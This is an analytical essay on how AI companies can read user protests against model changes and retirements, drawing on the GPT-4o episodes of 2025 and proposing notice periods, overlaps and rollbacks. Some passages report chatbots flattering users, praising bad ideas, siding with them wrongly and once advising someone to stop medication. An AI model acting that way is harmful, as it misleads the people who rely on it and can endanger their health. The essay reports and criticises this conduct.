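The complaints in a protest usually have different causes and call for different responses. A company that treats them all as one opinion can only reverse the change or keep it.

| Cause of the complaint | What would show it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The same people are content a few weeks later, and don't prefer the old replies when they can't see which is which | Explain the change and wait |
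| Loss of a tool | Testers give both versions the same task, and the new one does it worse | Fix the problem, and keep the old version available until then |
| Loss of a relationship | The user rejects a substitute that does every task as well, and stays sad after the practical problems are gone | Give notice, time to say goodbye and a way to keep the conversations |
| Evidence of harm | Tests find more false or dangerous replies, or people randomly assigned the new version end up worse off | Roll back or repair at once, whatever the usage figures |

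To find out whether people have got used to a change, the company has to track individual users as well as the number of complaints. Suppose 1,000 people complain in the first week and 200 in the eighth. If the company contacts the original 1,000 and finds that 500 are content, 200 are still complaining and 300 have cancelled, then only half have got used to the change, not the 80% that the fall in complaints suggests.

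A claim about a lost tool is the easiest to check, if the company has kept the old version. The user who said that GPT-5 was less creative could supply ten old prompts, and strangers could compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Claims about manner need the same test, because people may notice a real change but describe it wrongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, making the new model use more sympathetic phrases wouldn't satisfy the people who complained.

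Blind comparisons are less useful when people have a relationship with the chatbot. A woman who can't tell her old companion's replies from the new model's may still feel that the companion is gone, just as she would mind learning that someone had swapped her ring for an identical one. Her failure to tell the replies apart doesn't show that she is complaining only out of habit.

A single post can also contain several complaints, as in "He was my friend, he helped me with my job applications, and the new one told me to stop my tablets." A company that notices only the lost friendship may dismiss the dangerous advice about medication. Reviewers should look for possible harm first, and the company should answer a report like this one the same day, even if it comes from a single user.

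### Protests in both directions

Users complained in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter them, and again in August when OpenAI took the model away. These complaints do not by themselves show that users will object to every change or that the company may as well ignore them.

One better explanation is that the April complaints were about a version that OpenAI withdrew in less than a week, while the August ones were about the model it had restored. Somebody could sensibly dislike the first and miss the second. The protesters may also have been mostly different people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can annoy one small group in spring and another in summer, and both groups can be right about what suits them.

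The two protests also provided different kinds of evidence. In April, people posted replies in which the model praised obviously bad ideas, which anyone could read and judge. In August, many people posted about how much GPT-4o had meant to them. Those posts are good evidence of attachment but much weaker evidence of whether the model had been good for them. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew more attached to a warm model over a month while enjoying it less, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred the chatbot that wrongly took their side. People may therefore miss a model whether it harmed or helped them, though daily friendly conversation may well have helped somebody who was housebound.

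More worryingly, a model trained to please people may acquire defenders who make it hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning about this, which treats the attachment itself as a safety problem. The warning is reasonable, but a company could misuse it by treating every protest as a symptom of unhealthy attachment, so that users could never give valid evidence that the replacement is worse. In about 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection, users objected to this sort of dismissal. The company should still test the new model on the tasks that attached users say it fails.

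### Ways to make a change, and what they cost

Giving notice is a small burden for the company. It lets a novelist finish a draft and someone attached to a companion say goodbye, which one user Lai quotes particularly wished for. It also gives opponents time to organise, and for some people two weeks of waiting may be worse than a sudden end. OpenAI's 15 days' notice in 2026 was a clear improvement on August 2025, though short compared with the 90 days it later gave for o3.

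During an overlap, the company temporarily keeps both versions available, so people can move one task at a time and the company can compare the versions on real work. But the company has to pay to run and secure an old model that few people use. The overlap also prolongs any harm the old model does, and the people who stay longest are likely to be the most attached. OpenAI's overlap for GPT-4o lasted about six months, but only paying customers had access, which is an odd way to decide who gets longer to adjust.

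An opt-in trial can reveal faults before they reach everybody, but the volunteers aren't typical. Twitter announced in February 2016 that people who had used the ranked timeline tended to tweet more. However, keen users are more likely to try new features, so these people may have been tweeting more already. Inviting a random sample and comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would avoid this problem, but would require more people.

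When a new default does harm, the best remedy is a rollback, like OpenAI's in April 2025. A company can roll back only if it has kept the old version working, and doing so loses whatever the new version did better. A company that rolls back whenever a protest is loud enough also teaches people that loud protest works. Luka's partial rollback in 2023 avoided some of these problems by restoring the old behaviour only for users who had lost it.

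Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that no platform has yet deliberately designed how a companion should end. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, their proposals include gradual "sunset modes", readable, downloadable chat records, and a review of psychological effects before any major update. The researchers based these proposals mainly on English Reddit posts and haven't tested them. A gradual fade could be crueller than a fixed date, because a person might spend weeks watching a companion become unfamiliar.

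### Ending a default that people like

If a company has good evidence that its popular default harms some of the people who like it, the argument for ending it is that those people will have trouble noticing the harm. A man whose chatbot always tells him he is right feels well advised, and his brother, who is also harmed, has no say in the default. Waiting also makes the eventual loss worse, because users grow more attached over time and new ones arrive every day.

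The first argument for letting people choose is that they are adults and most of them will not be harmed. De Freitas himself says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. The evidence of harm usually consists of averages from short trials, and we can't conclude from those that a particular widow's evening conversations are bad for her. Removing the model can hurt people too, as the posts about mental health suggest. And users have some reason to be suspicious when a company cites their welfare to justify a decision that also saves it money.

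Both sides are arguing about quantities, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. In this example, 100,000 people use the old default, and it seriously harms one in 1,000 of them each month. Removing it suddenly causes a crisis for one in 200, and removing it after an overlap period causes a crisis for one in 500.

| Length of overlap | Harmed during the overlap | Crises on removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
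| None | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 month | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 months | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 6 months | 600 | 200 | 800 |

With these figures, a month's overlap is better than either a sudden end or a long overlap. All the rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the monthly harm were ten times smaller, a six-month overlap would harm 260 people, far fewer than a sudden end. The table also leaves out the good the old default does, which would favour a longer overlap or not retiring the old default at all.

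A company can give new users the safer default immediately, without waiting for better figures, because people who have never used the old one lose nothing if they don't get it. For existing users, it can first try to correct only the harmful behaviour, for example by making the chatbot disagree when it should while keeping its warmth and jokes. This may be difficult because training for warmth tends to make models less accurate, and some users will feel that a companion who disagrees with them is no longer the same one. The company should tell them what it has changed and why, and keep the old version long enough to check their complaints against it.
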